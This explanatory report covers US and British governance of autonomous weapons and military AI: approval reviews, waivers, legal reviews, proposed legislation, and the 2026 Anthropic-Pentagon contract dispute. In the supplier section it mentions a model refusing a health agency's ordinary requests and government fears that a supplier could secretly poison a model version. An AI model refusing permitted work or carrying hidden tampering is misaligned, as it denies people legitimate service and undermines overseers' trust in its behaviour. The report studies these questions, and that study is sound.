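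Updates also bring risks, because the same threshold can produce different results after retraining. If an update raised the rate of false flags in the earlier example from 2% to 4%, the commander would receive 396 false nominations instead of 198, with no visible change on the screen. The Pentagon requires further tests after changes to check that critical safety features have not degraded. It also requires a new senior review if the algorithms or intended targets differ substantially from those previously approved. At the same time, it wants developers to be able to reprogram these systems quickly. An army whose enemy changes tactics every week needs fast updates, but each one makes operators' experience with the previous version a less reliable guide. At the least, operators should learn what has changed before their next mission.

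### Writing the commander's intent into the software

Armies have long used a commander's intent, a short statement of what an operation should achieve, to guide subordinates who cannot ask for orders. It lets them adapt when the plan fails. Elise Annett and James Giordano, researchers at the National Defense University in Washington, want to build such guidance into software through a model they call synthesized command and control, or SYNTHComm.

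In *Synthesized Command & Control*, a May 2026 essay in Breaking Defense, Annett and Giordano propose translating the commander's authority into constraints and weightings that shape everything the system does. They reject the usual answer to worries about military AI, which is that a person must approve each strike. By the time the person is asked, the software may already have positioned forces and ranked targets in ways that leave few real options. Requiring approval at every earlier step would sacrifice the speed that makes AI attractive.

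Whoever sets the weightings in planning software can largely decide which plan an army follows. Suppose a commander wants to take a river crossing by dawn, keep the bridge intact and avoid harming civilians. A constraint could forbid any strike within 200 metres of the bridge, and a weighting would have to compare delay with civilian harm. Plan A takes the crossing two hours sooner than plan B but would probably kill three more civilians. If the software treats each expected death as equal to 30 minutes of delay, the three deaths count as 90 minutes and it chooses plan A. If it treats each one as equal to an hour, they count as 180 minutes and it chooses plan B.

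The Breaking Defense essay describes the weighting in signal-processing terms. A(f) represents the system's behaviour across a range of frequencies. Low frequencies stand for things that change slowly, such as the commander's intent and policy limits, and high frequencies for quick reactions to events. A weighting function, W(f), preserves the slow part and strengthens or weakens the fast part according to the situation, much as an equaliser adjusts bass and treble. The result, S(f), is what the system does. This is still a sketch, as the essay gives no method for assigning a frequency to a decision to fire. It also uses S(f) for both the resulting behaviour and the constraints that supervisors impose.

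It is also unclear how much human approval would remain. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, wanted a person to evaluate and approve each engagement immediately. Designers would encode the system's basic logic, commanders would set the mission's limits, and field supervisors could override the system. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, published a week before the essay, still included mandatory human checkpoints when a situation escalates past a defined level. The essay does not mention these checkpoints and moves authority from real-time decisions to the design of the system. If the checkpoints remain, encoded intent is an extra safeguard that improves the options people see, but otherwise it replaces the approval of individual attacks.

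The safest place to try the idea is probably in planning, where people have time to disagree with the software. Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026), in *A Framework for Adaptive Human-AI Teaming in Military Contexts*, apply it to the US Army's planning process and define roles for commanders, staffs and AI at each stage. According to Maritime Magazines' *Team Players*, the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military, has sought a related tool for use closer to operations. This "orchestrator" would take a commander's aims, limits and priorities in plain language and leave the tactical execution to machines. Commanders could then set the intent themselves shortly before a mission, but they would need to know how the software had interpreted their words. Human staffs check their understanding of an order by repeating it in their own terms. Software could similarly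 display the constraints it had derived and what it would do in a few sample cases.

The main objection is that designers cannot foresee the circumstances in which the law will require a judgement. Human Rights Watch (2016) argued that a decision to use force requires "prudential judgment", the ability to apply broad principles and past experience to a particular situation, and not just a numerical analysis of lawful and unlawful attacks. The law of war forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. In the river example, the advantage of taking the crossing quickly may vanish if the enemy has already retreated or a ceasefire is an hour away. A fixed weighting of deaths against minutes would not adjust for either. Annett and Giordano themselves wrote in 2025 that only human reasoning can assess proportionality, which is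 hard to reconcile with leaving that comparison to a weighting.

Defenders of encoded limits can reply that designers do not have to foresee the whole war if the task is narrow enough. The earlier example supports them. Suppose a commander confines the search to a military vehicle park with 60 military vehicles and 40 other objects. At the same low threshold, the software would make 57 correct nominations and about one false one, raising the correct share from 32% to about 98%. Narrowing the area increases that share by more than raising the threshold did, without causing the software to miss a larger proportion of the vehicles. Even Human Rights Watch, which wants a treaty against weapons without meaningful human control, accepted that the Pentagon's lighter review of supervised weapons that defend against incoming objects may be legitimate.

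The reply is convincing for a ship under missile attack in open water, where few legal questions can arise that the designers have not considered. It is weaker for the vehicle park, where the error rates may not apply because a civilian fuel truck on a base looks more like a military vehicle than a shed does. The park may also be next to a town, and software that looks only for vehicles, like the drone that recognised only tanks, would not notice families sheltering among the trucks.

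## Who may approve a weapon for development and fielding?

Before a commander can use a weapon that can choose its own targets, someone has to decide that it is worth building and, later, that it is fit to give to troops. In the United States, three senior officials make each decision for many such weapons under the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 (2023). They approve a type of weapon and its intended use, and commanders can then use it within those limits without asking the officials to approve each attack.

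### Which weapons need senior approval

The rule covers autonomous weapon systems, including any that also have a semi-autonomous mode. An armed service therefore cannot avoid the review by promising that operators will approve each target if the weapon also has a mode intended for attacks without their approval. Four kinds of weapon are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that protect occupied bases, or ships, aircraft and vehicles with people aboard, against attacks that are very fast or come in overwhelming numbers
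- operator-supervised weapons that protect drones and uncrewed vessels on operations
- autonomous weapons whose force is neither lethal nor physical, such as some jammers

The last three exemptions apply only to attacks on "materiel", meaning equipment, not people. The Phalanx gun qualifies when it defends a crewed ship against missiles. A gun that shoots at people climbing a base's fence does not, even if a guard is watching. An aircraft is equipment even when it carries people, so an air-defence battery that could shoot down an airliner by mistake may well be exempt. The second exemption exists because defenders have so little time to respond, not because such weapons are unlikely to harm bystanders.

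Exempt weapons still go through the Pentagon's ordinary purchasing process. The department's purchasing guidance must also require a written record of why a weapon is exempt, once before development and again before fielding.

It can be hard to tell whether a weapon is exempt, as with the swarm whose target tanks scatter before it arrives. The directive is clearer about a drone that attacks any tank of a certain model. Such a drone is autonomous because a model is a general class, not a specific target group. A service that wants a drone has an incentive to call it semi-autonomous. A working group of policy, legal, testing and military staff can advise on whether a weapon needs the review, but only if a service or agency asks.

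### The two approvals

Suppose the Army wants a drone that searches for mobile missile launchers and attacks them without an operator's approval. The secretary of the Army must submit it for approval twice.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for research and engineering, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
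| Human judgement | The design allows for it | Demonstrations of the weapon, its controls and its training have shown that people can exercise it |
| Testing | Plans exist | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, including enemy action |
| Failures | The design keeps them rare and limits their effects | Safeguards are in place, and someone is monitoring changes in surroundings, data and use |
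| Correction | No separate check | Tests have shown that programmers can correct unintended behaviour quickly |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

The under secretaries are civilians, and the vice chairman is the country's second-highest-ranking officer. All three must agree each time, so the weapon goes no further if any of them does nothing. Engineers mature the technology and review a preliminary design before formal development begins, so they may already have chosen the target categories and much of the training data by then. Fielding means any operational use, even of a prototype, but not tests, exercises or experiments.

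At the second review, the officials can reject a weapon that did badly in its tests. That may be difficult, because by then the department has spent years and a lot of money on it, and commanders may be asking for it.

The directive ties the standard of testing to the possible consequences of an unintended attack, but sets no maximum error rate. A drone that mistakes one lorry in fifty for a missile launcher might be acceptable over an empty desert but not over a motorway.

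For the same reason, an approval does not cover every later use. A substantial change in the drone's missions, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures calls for a new review, as does a change in its algorithms or targets. The directive does not define "substantial", so a desert with one busy road might count as the approved environment or as a new one. The people who want to use the drone will probably be the first to decide which.

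Combatant commanders also sometimes need the senior officials' approval to use exempt weapons. For example, a commander would need it before using a base's defensive gun against vehicles driving past several kilometres away.

### Testing and operator training

The officials rely on evidence from developers and the armed services, who check that the weapon's hardware and software meet requirements, then test it under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. They must also look for behaviour that nobody designed or expected. These duties also apply to semi-autonomous weapons and to weapons bought through a faster purchasing route.

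Testing continues after the first operational trials. Testers treat a weapon as a set of operating states, which for the Army's drone might be launching, searching, tracking, attacking and returning. Suppose an update lets the drone go straight from returning to attacking if it spots a launcher. This adds a new step between existing states, and under the directive such a change may require testing the whole system again. Five states allow 20 possible steps from one to another. Testing each step once in three kinds of weather, with and without jamming, takes 120 trials. Measuring how often the drone fails would require repeating them.

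The services must certify that operators have been trained in the weapon's capabilities, the doctrine for its use and the tactics. They must also review the training periodically so that operators and commanders understand the weapon's limits in realistic conditions. This training could help the commander who sends a drone after tanks in farmland, if it covers the cases where the drone failed. Certifying that an operator took the course doesn't establish how they will judge a target after ten hours on duty.

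The Pentagon's office for operational testing is separate from the services, and its director reports to the secretary of defense. The director approves test plans for the largest programmes and for others under the office's oversight, and evaluates whether the weapons have met the standards. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office's staff cut by about half, calling some of its work redundant. In 2026, the Pentagon's budget request proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

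The services do much of the testing themselves, so weapons would still be tested with a smaller office. But the services also want the weapons they test, and the office exists partly to correct for that bias. With fewer staff, it will probably have to oversee fewer programmes or examine each less closely. The three officials could then follow every step of the directive and still approve a weapon on weaker evidence.

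### The waiver

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The vice chairman or any of the three under secretaries may request a waiver. The directive does not define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts.

The waiver clause covers the two approvals and the list of things the officials must verify. It does not mention the separate duties to test the weapon, review its legality and use it with appropriate care. As written, then, the Army would still have to test its drone, but no senior official would have to confirm the testing before troops used the drone.

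Congress has since added a duty to report waivers. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) explains that section 1061 of the 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees in writing within 30 days of issuing a waiver. The notice must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex, and must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver should last. Lawfare adds that the section gives Congress a view of the department's legal analysis. The section does not let Congress block a waiver, and troops may have been using the weapon for a month by the time Congress is notified.

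### How often have officials used the review?

DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* describes the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it has applied the directive and to which weapons. There is no public count of requests, approvals, refusals or waivers, or record of how long a review usually takes.

The defence committees should know more because of two earlier reporting duties, which Basumallik and colleagues list. The 2024 defence act requires the Pentagon to brief the committees within 30 days of changing the directive, and the 2025 act requires annual reports through 2029 on the Pentagon's approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

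In July 2026 Just Security reported no sign that the United States had deployed fully autonomous offensive weapons. It read the directive as not currently authorising them, but noted that the Pentagon had never directly said so. The directive sets conditions for approving such weapons rather than forbidding them, and officials could approve one without announcing it. Projects such as Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis, may eventually need the review.

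If officials have held few reviews, one reason may be that developers find the process so slow that they design weapons to require an operator's approval and so avoid review. Commanders may also not trust autonomous weapons enough to want them, or most of the weapons the services need may be exempt. Only in the first case would a faster review put many more autonomous weapons into service.

### The order to rewrite the directive

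On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which orders the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. According to DefenseScoop, the memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews to keep up with what AI can do. Hegseth had already argued in a January AI strategy memo, which Basumallik and colleagues quote, that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment".

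Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona and a former Marine, objected a week later in a letter to Hegseth. Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead to accidental attacks on American or allied troops and on civilians. An ally might respond by closing its bases or airspace to US forces. That would give an enemy a reason to cause such an attack by manipulating a weapon that the Pentagon had fielded in haste.

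In a letter, Gallego asked the department six questions and requested answers by June 26. They included how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, whether allies had been told about autonomous weapons on their territory, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a new Pentagon body, had staff who work on civilian harm. He also asked about targeting recommendations from software.

Supporters of a faster process have a reasonable case too. Russia's V2U shows that other armies are already using such weapons, and a year-long review of a drone may end after the enemy has learned to jam it. But the existing directive exempts many defensive weapons and allows a waiver in an emergency. To show that the review is the obstacle, the Pentagon would need to say how many useful weapons the review has delayed, and for how long. Gallego's case also has a gap. A 90-day deadline for rewriting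 a policy does not by itself shorten the testing of any weapon, so the danger depends on what the new text removes.

The deadline fell on September 3. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new directive by early December, so the 2023 version remains the latest public text. If officials have changed the policy without publishing it, the law still requires them to brief the defence committees.

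Other plans could change who submits weapons for approval. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the team setting up the new command would discuss "acquisition and service-like authorities" with Congress by the end of December. According to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. Under the 2023 directive, the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies submit weapons for approval. A new command that bought its own weapons would need a place in that process. Its commander could then be responsible both for proposing an autonomous weapon and for getting forces to use it quickly.

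Vincent (2026) reported in November, in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, that the Pentagon is also trying to speed up approval of weapons that shoot down drones. Many of these weapons probably do not need the senior review because they defend people or equipment against fast attacks, so their delays more likely come from ordinary purchasing and testing.

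### What Congress may put into law

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the 2027 defence bill that would write the existing senior review into law and add rules for the weapons themselves. The department can currently change the review by rewriting its own directive, but if the bill became law, only Congress could repeal the requirement. The Arms Control Association describes the draft in enough detail to compare it with the directive.

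| Subject | Senate committee's draft | Directive 3000.09 (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Human intervention | Operators can supervise the system and intervene or end its action | Operators have clear procedures for switching functions on and off; only operator-supervised weapons must, by definition, let them stop an attack |
| Manual fallback | Fail-safe mechanisms let a person take manual control | No general requirement for manual control |
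| Target selection | The system keeps records of the data and logic it used | Relevant staff can audit the technology and data sources, but there is no explicit duty to record each selection |
| Incidents | A repository collects failures, unintended behaviour and near misses | Programmes monitor their systems, with no central repository |
| Testing | The law sets criteria, and the operational testing office must ensure that systems work as expected | Similar criteria, as department policy |

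The draft also has a clause on nuclear weapons. It largely follows a bill by two Democratic senators, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and borrows substantially from another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The committee's Republican majority accepted the text. It did not try to stop the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

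The rule on intervention would be the greatest change for a weapon like the Army's drone. A drone with no radio link after launch would have difficulty meeting the rule if it were read literally, since nobody could supervise the drone or take manual control. Compliance would depend largely on whether a shutdown programmed in advance counted as a means of ending its action. Records of target selection would be easier to provide, though a drone that explodes on its target would lose any records it had not already transmitted.

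None of this is law. In July the House passed its own bill by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*), a week after Democrats blocked the Senate version in protest at the war in Iran. On December 8 the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text that draws on the committee's draft and the House bill. Both chambers must still pass this text, and the president must sign it.

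It is not clear which of the Senate committee's rules survive in the negotiated bill, the House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Its first two titles deal with purchasing and research, and none of their section headings refers to human judgement, manual control, records of target selection or an incident repository. Section 217 concerns a "test and evaluation repository", which, judging by the heading, is different from an incident repository. Section 212 deals with the operational testing office's deputy directors and access to its annual reports, but the heading does not show whether the office will keep its budget.

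Those headings are weak evidence that negotiators dropped the rules, because they may appear in a later title. An earlier House Armed Services Committee print, for example, put the update of policy on autonomous and AI-enabled systems in section 1513. For now, the directive's review and the three reporting duties are in force, and the committee's additions are proposals.

### The legal review of new weapons

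The senior review decides whether the Pentagon wants a weapon, while lawyers separately examine whether anyone could use it lawfully. Most states must conduct this legal review under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The article requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, or a new "means or method of warfare", to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its own policy requires legal reviews, and Directive 3000.09 applies that requirement to the purchase or modification of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

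Each state reviews its own weapons. It does not have to publish the result, and no international body checks the review. Its lawyers first ask whether a treaty bans the weapon outright. They then ask whether it would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a military target and limit its effects. They judge the weapon by its normal, expected use, so a rifle passes even though a soldier could murder someone with it.

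The question about direction is much harder to answer for an autonomous weapon. A soldier aims a rifle, but a searching drone's choice of target depends on its software and surroundings. The lawyers therefore need test results for the places where troops will use it. They might conclude that the drone is lawful in an evacuated area but not in a town. This finding protects civilians only if the commander receives it as a limit on the mission and someone repeats the review when an update changes how the drone selects targets.

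Software that only proposes targets may never reach these lawyers. Because it does not fire, a state can classify it as an office tool rather than a weapon. The missile has passed its own review, the drone that films the area counts as a surveillance aircraft, and the software that connects them counts as data analysis. Each classification is defensible on its own, but no one has examined the combination. This can happen under Directive 3000.09, which excludes systems that are not weapon systems.

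The words "means or method of warfare" could cover more than weapons. Some lawyers argue that they cover a program if armed forces use it to decide whom to attack. The objection is that maps, binoculars and spreadsheets also help people choose targets, and no one could review them all. A workable test would be whether staff use the software's output to nominate or rank particular targets. A program that produces a daily list of buildings to bomb would meet that test, but a map alone would not.

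Even a careful review might not prevent the worst uses of such software. Suppose a program nominates 50 sites a day for a team with 25 working hours between them, which gives them 30 minutes for each site. The lawyers conclude that the program is lawful because people will catch its mistakes. A year later the commander wants 500 sites a day from the same team, which leaves three minutes for each. The software, its error rate and the review have not changed, but the checks the lawyers relied on have almost disappeared. The law of war still requires precautions in each attack, so the commander may be acting unlawfully, but a review done when the program was bought would not show this.

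The 2026 defence act covers part of this gap. According to Basumallik and colleagues, it gives the Pentagon until June 2027 to develop a standard way to assess its AI models, including their performance and compliance with ethical principles, and until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems. But a "major" system is one with at least 500 users a year in the department. A program that 40 officers use to select targets would not count as major, though it could do far more harm than one that helps thousands of staff write emails.

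### How Britain divides the task

Britain has ratified Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 binds it. Military lawyers at the defence ministry's centre for concepts and doctrine carry out the legal reviews it requires. In November 2024 the ministry added wider rules with JSP 936, a directive on "dependable" AI. The directive applies to AI throughout British defence, including software that does not fire weapons, and makes senior officers in each part of the organisation responsible for how AI is used there. The level of scrutiny depends on the assessed risk.

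The American senior review depends on what a weapon can do, whatever technology it uses. An old-fashioned loitering munition that homes in on any enemy radar may need approval from three top officials, even if it contains no AI. A program that ranks thousands of human targets does not need their approval. Britain's JSP 936 covers the ranking program because it uses AI. It might not cover the munition, which would still need an Article 36 review.

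For target-selection software, the British approach is the better starting point, since the ministry does not have to call a program a weapon before examining it. But it relies more on officials to assess risk, and they could underrate a program's risk because a person makes the final decision. The American rule is narrower but harder to avoid once a weapon clearly falls under it, because it names the officials who must approve. Britain also rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", a standard as open to interpretation as the American one.

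## Can the supplier of an AI model limit its military use?

A company that sells an AI model to the armed forces can refuse to allow certain uses, but it has no power to forbid an attack. The Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, disputed this distinction in 2026. Claude is a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text that can analyse documents, write code and carry out tasks with little supervision. The fullest public account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which quotes both sides' emails, memos and public statements.

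### The demand for "any lawful use"

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic later supplied Claude Gov, a version for national security work, and in July 2025 won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but banned lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

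In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission to use Claude "for all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into all contracts for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft wording for three months with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering.

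Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon shut a supplier out of sensitive computer systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits, which would treat the company as essential to national security rather than as a danger to it.

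Amodei publicly refused on February 26. He wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he said current technology could not support some uses safely and reliably.

### The government's measures and the two lawsuits

The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and barred all military contractors from doing any business with it. He signed the formal designation on March 3, relying on two laws. On March 4 Michael emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." A day later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180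 days.

Anthropic filed two lawsuits in different courts on March 9, one for each law. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on March 26, and on August 27 she ruled for the company on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the law before her concerned covert sabotage by an adversary, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms.

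The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled the other way on the second law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court declined in April to suspend the designation, citing the danger of judges managing military technology during a war. On September 25 it upheld the designation, two to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the majority found the designation a reasonable response to Anthropic's refusal and rejected the claim of retaliation.

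The rulings leave the Pentagon free to exclude Claude from its own supply chain, but Lin's decision blocks the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. Government lawyers had already retreated from that order by giving an assurance that contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to a law firm's summary, Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would agree, because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

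Neither court decided whether a company may limit how armed forces use its product. Lin accepted that the Pentagon can choose any supplier it likes, and Anthropic had offered to help it switch. The judges disagreed about how severely the government may treat a supplier that refuses its terms.

### What other laboratories accepted

Hegseth's policy covers every new AI contract, so any laboratory that signs one presumably must accept "any lawful use". OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed in a leaked memo as "safety theater". If the reports are right, OpenAI may have kept some limits in its technology while giving the Pentagon broad permission in the contract.

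OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not claim a say over military operations. According to a partial transcript quoted by the technology blog Techdirt, he told employees in March that they might approve of one military action and disapprove of another, but "You don't get to weigh in on that." Anthropic stated much the same position on particular operations, but the companies differed over whether a supplier's contract should rule out whole categories of use.

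### Five ways to affect use

A supplier can affect how a military uses a model through a contract and by other means. The court record shows how much power each of these means gave Anthropic over Claude Gov.

| Means | How it can limit use | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | The customer promises not to use the model for certain tasks | It could not enforce the two bans technically or see how the Pentagon used Claude |
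| Trained refusals | The model declines a request | The commercial version refused some requests from a US health agency in 2025; Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this |
| Technical safeguards | Separate software detects harmful activity and may block it | The software only recorded risk scores, which Anthropic could not see, and could not block anything |
| Updates | A new version behaves differently | Anthropic had to train a replacement model, which the Pentagon and cloud companies tested before use |
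| Withdrawal | The supplier stops providing the model | It could not shut down or alter a model already in service |

A model trained to refuse certain requests will still refuse them after the contract changes. The Pentagon could obtain the right to use a model for any lawful purpose and still find, in the middle of an operation, that it will not answer a question about explosives. The D.C. Circuit's majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", which describes such a refusal better than a contractual ban that both sides have read. Tests before deployment can reveal many refusals, but only for the kinds of request that testers think to try.

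The government's account of the danger changed during the case. On March 17 Michael told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that Anthropic might well switch Claude off or alter it during an operation. A week later he wrote only about updates, and government lawyers then argued that the company could secretly "poison" a future version. Such tampering might be hard to find if it affected only rare requests, but many software suppliers could do the same. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than other models whose workings nobody can fully inspect, so its case against Anthropic in particular rested on distrust of the company.

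Refusing to supply later versions would be a slower form of pressure. The old model would keep working but fall behind other armies' models. The president's ban on disabling deployed models does not obviously oblige companies to build the next one.

### Withholding a tool and forbidding an attack

Anthropic's terms gave it no power to approve or veto attacks. A commander who could not use Claude to direct a drone swarm could still send the drones with a person choosing each target, or use another company's model.

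Michael nevertheless wrote that the company had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that at a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the bans. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. The two accounts are compatible because Anthropic could see the call as a way to relax a ban, while an officer facing incoming missiles would see it as a requirement to get a company executive's consent before the software could respond.

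When a military depends on an AI model, the power to withhold it can work almost like a veto. Suppose a headquarters uses a model to search 2,400 images for a missile launcher that will probably move within an hour, and the model refuses the task. Six analysts, each taking 30 seconds per image, would need three hours and 20 minutes to check them all, so the launcher escapes. The commander had full authority to strike it throughout but could not locate it in time.

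If the staff had known a month earlier that the model would not do this work, they could have arranged for another model or more analysts. A published ban is therefore less dangerous to an operation than an unexpected refusal, even if the ban covers more uses. The danger also depends on whether the forces have an alternative. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, which suggests that it could not replace the model quickly.

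### Who should set the limits?

The government's main argument is that voters can remove a president and Congress can cut a war's funding, but neither chooses the head of a software company. If every supplier could add its own conditions to the law, a commander might need to know which parts of a plan each company's terms allowed. Thayer (2026) objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the conservative America First Policy Institute, that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

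The Pentagon also denied wanting the uses that Anthropic had banned. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". If so, the bans would have restricted little that the Pentagon planned to do, and its objection was to a company having the right to impose them. But a government may reasonably refuse a condition it has no plans to break, especially if it might need the forbidden use in a later war.

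Anthropic's case rested partly on reliability. Amodei told Michael in January that the proposed limits came from the company's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and did not question the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. This argument fits the Pentagon's rule that commanders must use autonomous weapons consistently with their design and testing. A helicopter's maker can similarly say that it is unsafe above a certain altitude. The Pentagon may still do its own tests and disagree, and a later model might pass them, so this argument supports a temporary limit.

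Both sides of the dispute relied on the unpredictability of these models. Amodei gave it as a reason to keep Claude out of autonomous weapons. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that, at a hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas treated it as a reason to let the Pentagon exclude Claude, since the model might not do what the government wanted. But unpredictability is also a reason to be careful with whichever model replaces Claude.

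The company also argued that the law has not kept up with AI. Amodei wrote that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". For example, an official might lawfully read one person's public posts, but a model could use similar material to compile files on millions of people. A clause allowing any lawful use also does not protect the supplier if the Pentagon later relaxes its directive on autonomy in weapons.

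A company's refusal covers only its own product, and the Pentagon can turn to a rival, so it does not follow that a company should fill the gap in the law for everyone. Congress could set a limit that applies to every supplier, but the Arms Control Association found the Senate committee's draft defence bill less specific about domestic surveillance than proposals from individual Democratic senators. Until Congress passes such a law, a company's right to decline looks easier to defend than a right to supervise how the military uses a model the company has already sold.

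The size of the penalty matters too. In its petition for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the September ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Losing a contract is an ordinary commercial risk. If a supplier could also lose its other customers for saying a model is unfit for a task, it might keep its doubts to itself, and commanders would know less about the tools they rely on. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers were among those who filed briefs supporting Anthropic.

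### Replaceable models

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) proposes an engineering answer to the government's worry. It defines decision sovereignty as a state's control over which outputs may inform which actions, which model does each task, when versions change, what the system refuses, what it records, and who gives final approval. A military can have a person in the loop and still lack this control if a supplier's rules determine which options that person sees.

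In one proposed design, companies supply models that only analyse data and make recommendations. Each model returns its results in a common format to state-owned software. That software checks the results against the state's rules, sends doubtful or serious cases to more senior people, and records which model and version produced them. No output can trigger an attack until an authorised person approves it. If a supplier withdraws or a model refuses a task, the software switches to another model or to a reduced service that staff have planned in advance.

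Switching models would help the headquarters searching for the launcher, provided that another model was ready and would accept the task. If all the best suppliers trained their models to refuse the task, the state would have to build its own model or accept a weaker one. A replacement would also have its own thresholds and training choices, so staff would need to test it before relying on it. Wei and Shu's argument is conceptual, with no experiments, and they withhold the details of the proprietary system behind it, so outsiders cannot yet tell how well switching would work.

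The design also avoids the half of the Anthropic dispute that concerns lethal autonomous warfare. A state that followed the design would never let a model start an attack without a person's approval, so its own rules would probably keep it within Anthropic's ban. A state that wanted lethal autonomous weapons would have to abandon the rule that outputs stay advisory.

That rule offers little protection against mass surveillance. Much of the harm occurs when a model compiles files on millions of people, even if an official must approve any action against them. Wei and Shu's system would record how officials used the model, but the state would own those records, and a court or an inspector could examine them only if the law allowed it.

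## Who assigns a weapon to a target or an area?

Commanders, with the help of large staffs, choose what a weapon attacks, not the company that supplies a model or the officials who approve the weapon for service. They do so through the targeting cycle, which runs from a commander's aims to the attack and the assessment of its results. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), American doctrine for operations that involve several armed services, divides the cycle into six phases, which can overlap.

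| Phase | What staff prepare or recommend | What commanders decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives and guidance | Draft objectives and ways to measure progress | Aims, priorities, the criteria for identifying a target, and who may approve what |
| 2. Target development | Research on possible targets and a ranked draft list | Which targets are valid |
| 3. Capabilities analysis | Suitable weapons for each target and estimates of the harm to civilians | Which weapons to consider |
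| 4. Decision and force assignment | A plan that matches forces to targets | Whether to approve, reject or amend the list |
| 5. Planning and execution | Routes, timing and news of any changes | Whether each attack still goes ahead |
| 6. Assessment | Estimates of the damage and proposals for further strikes | Whether to strike again |

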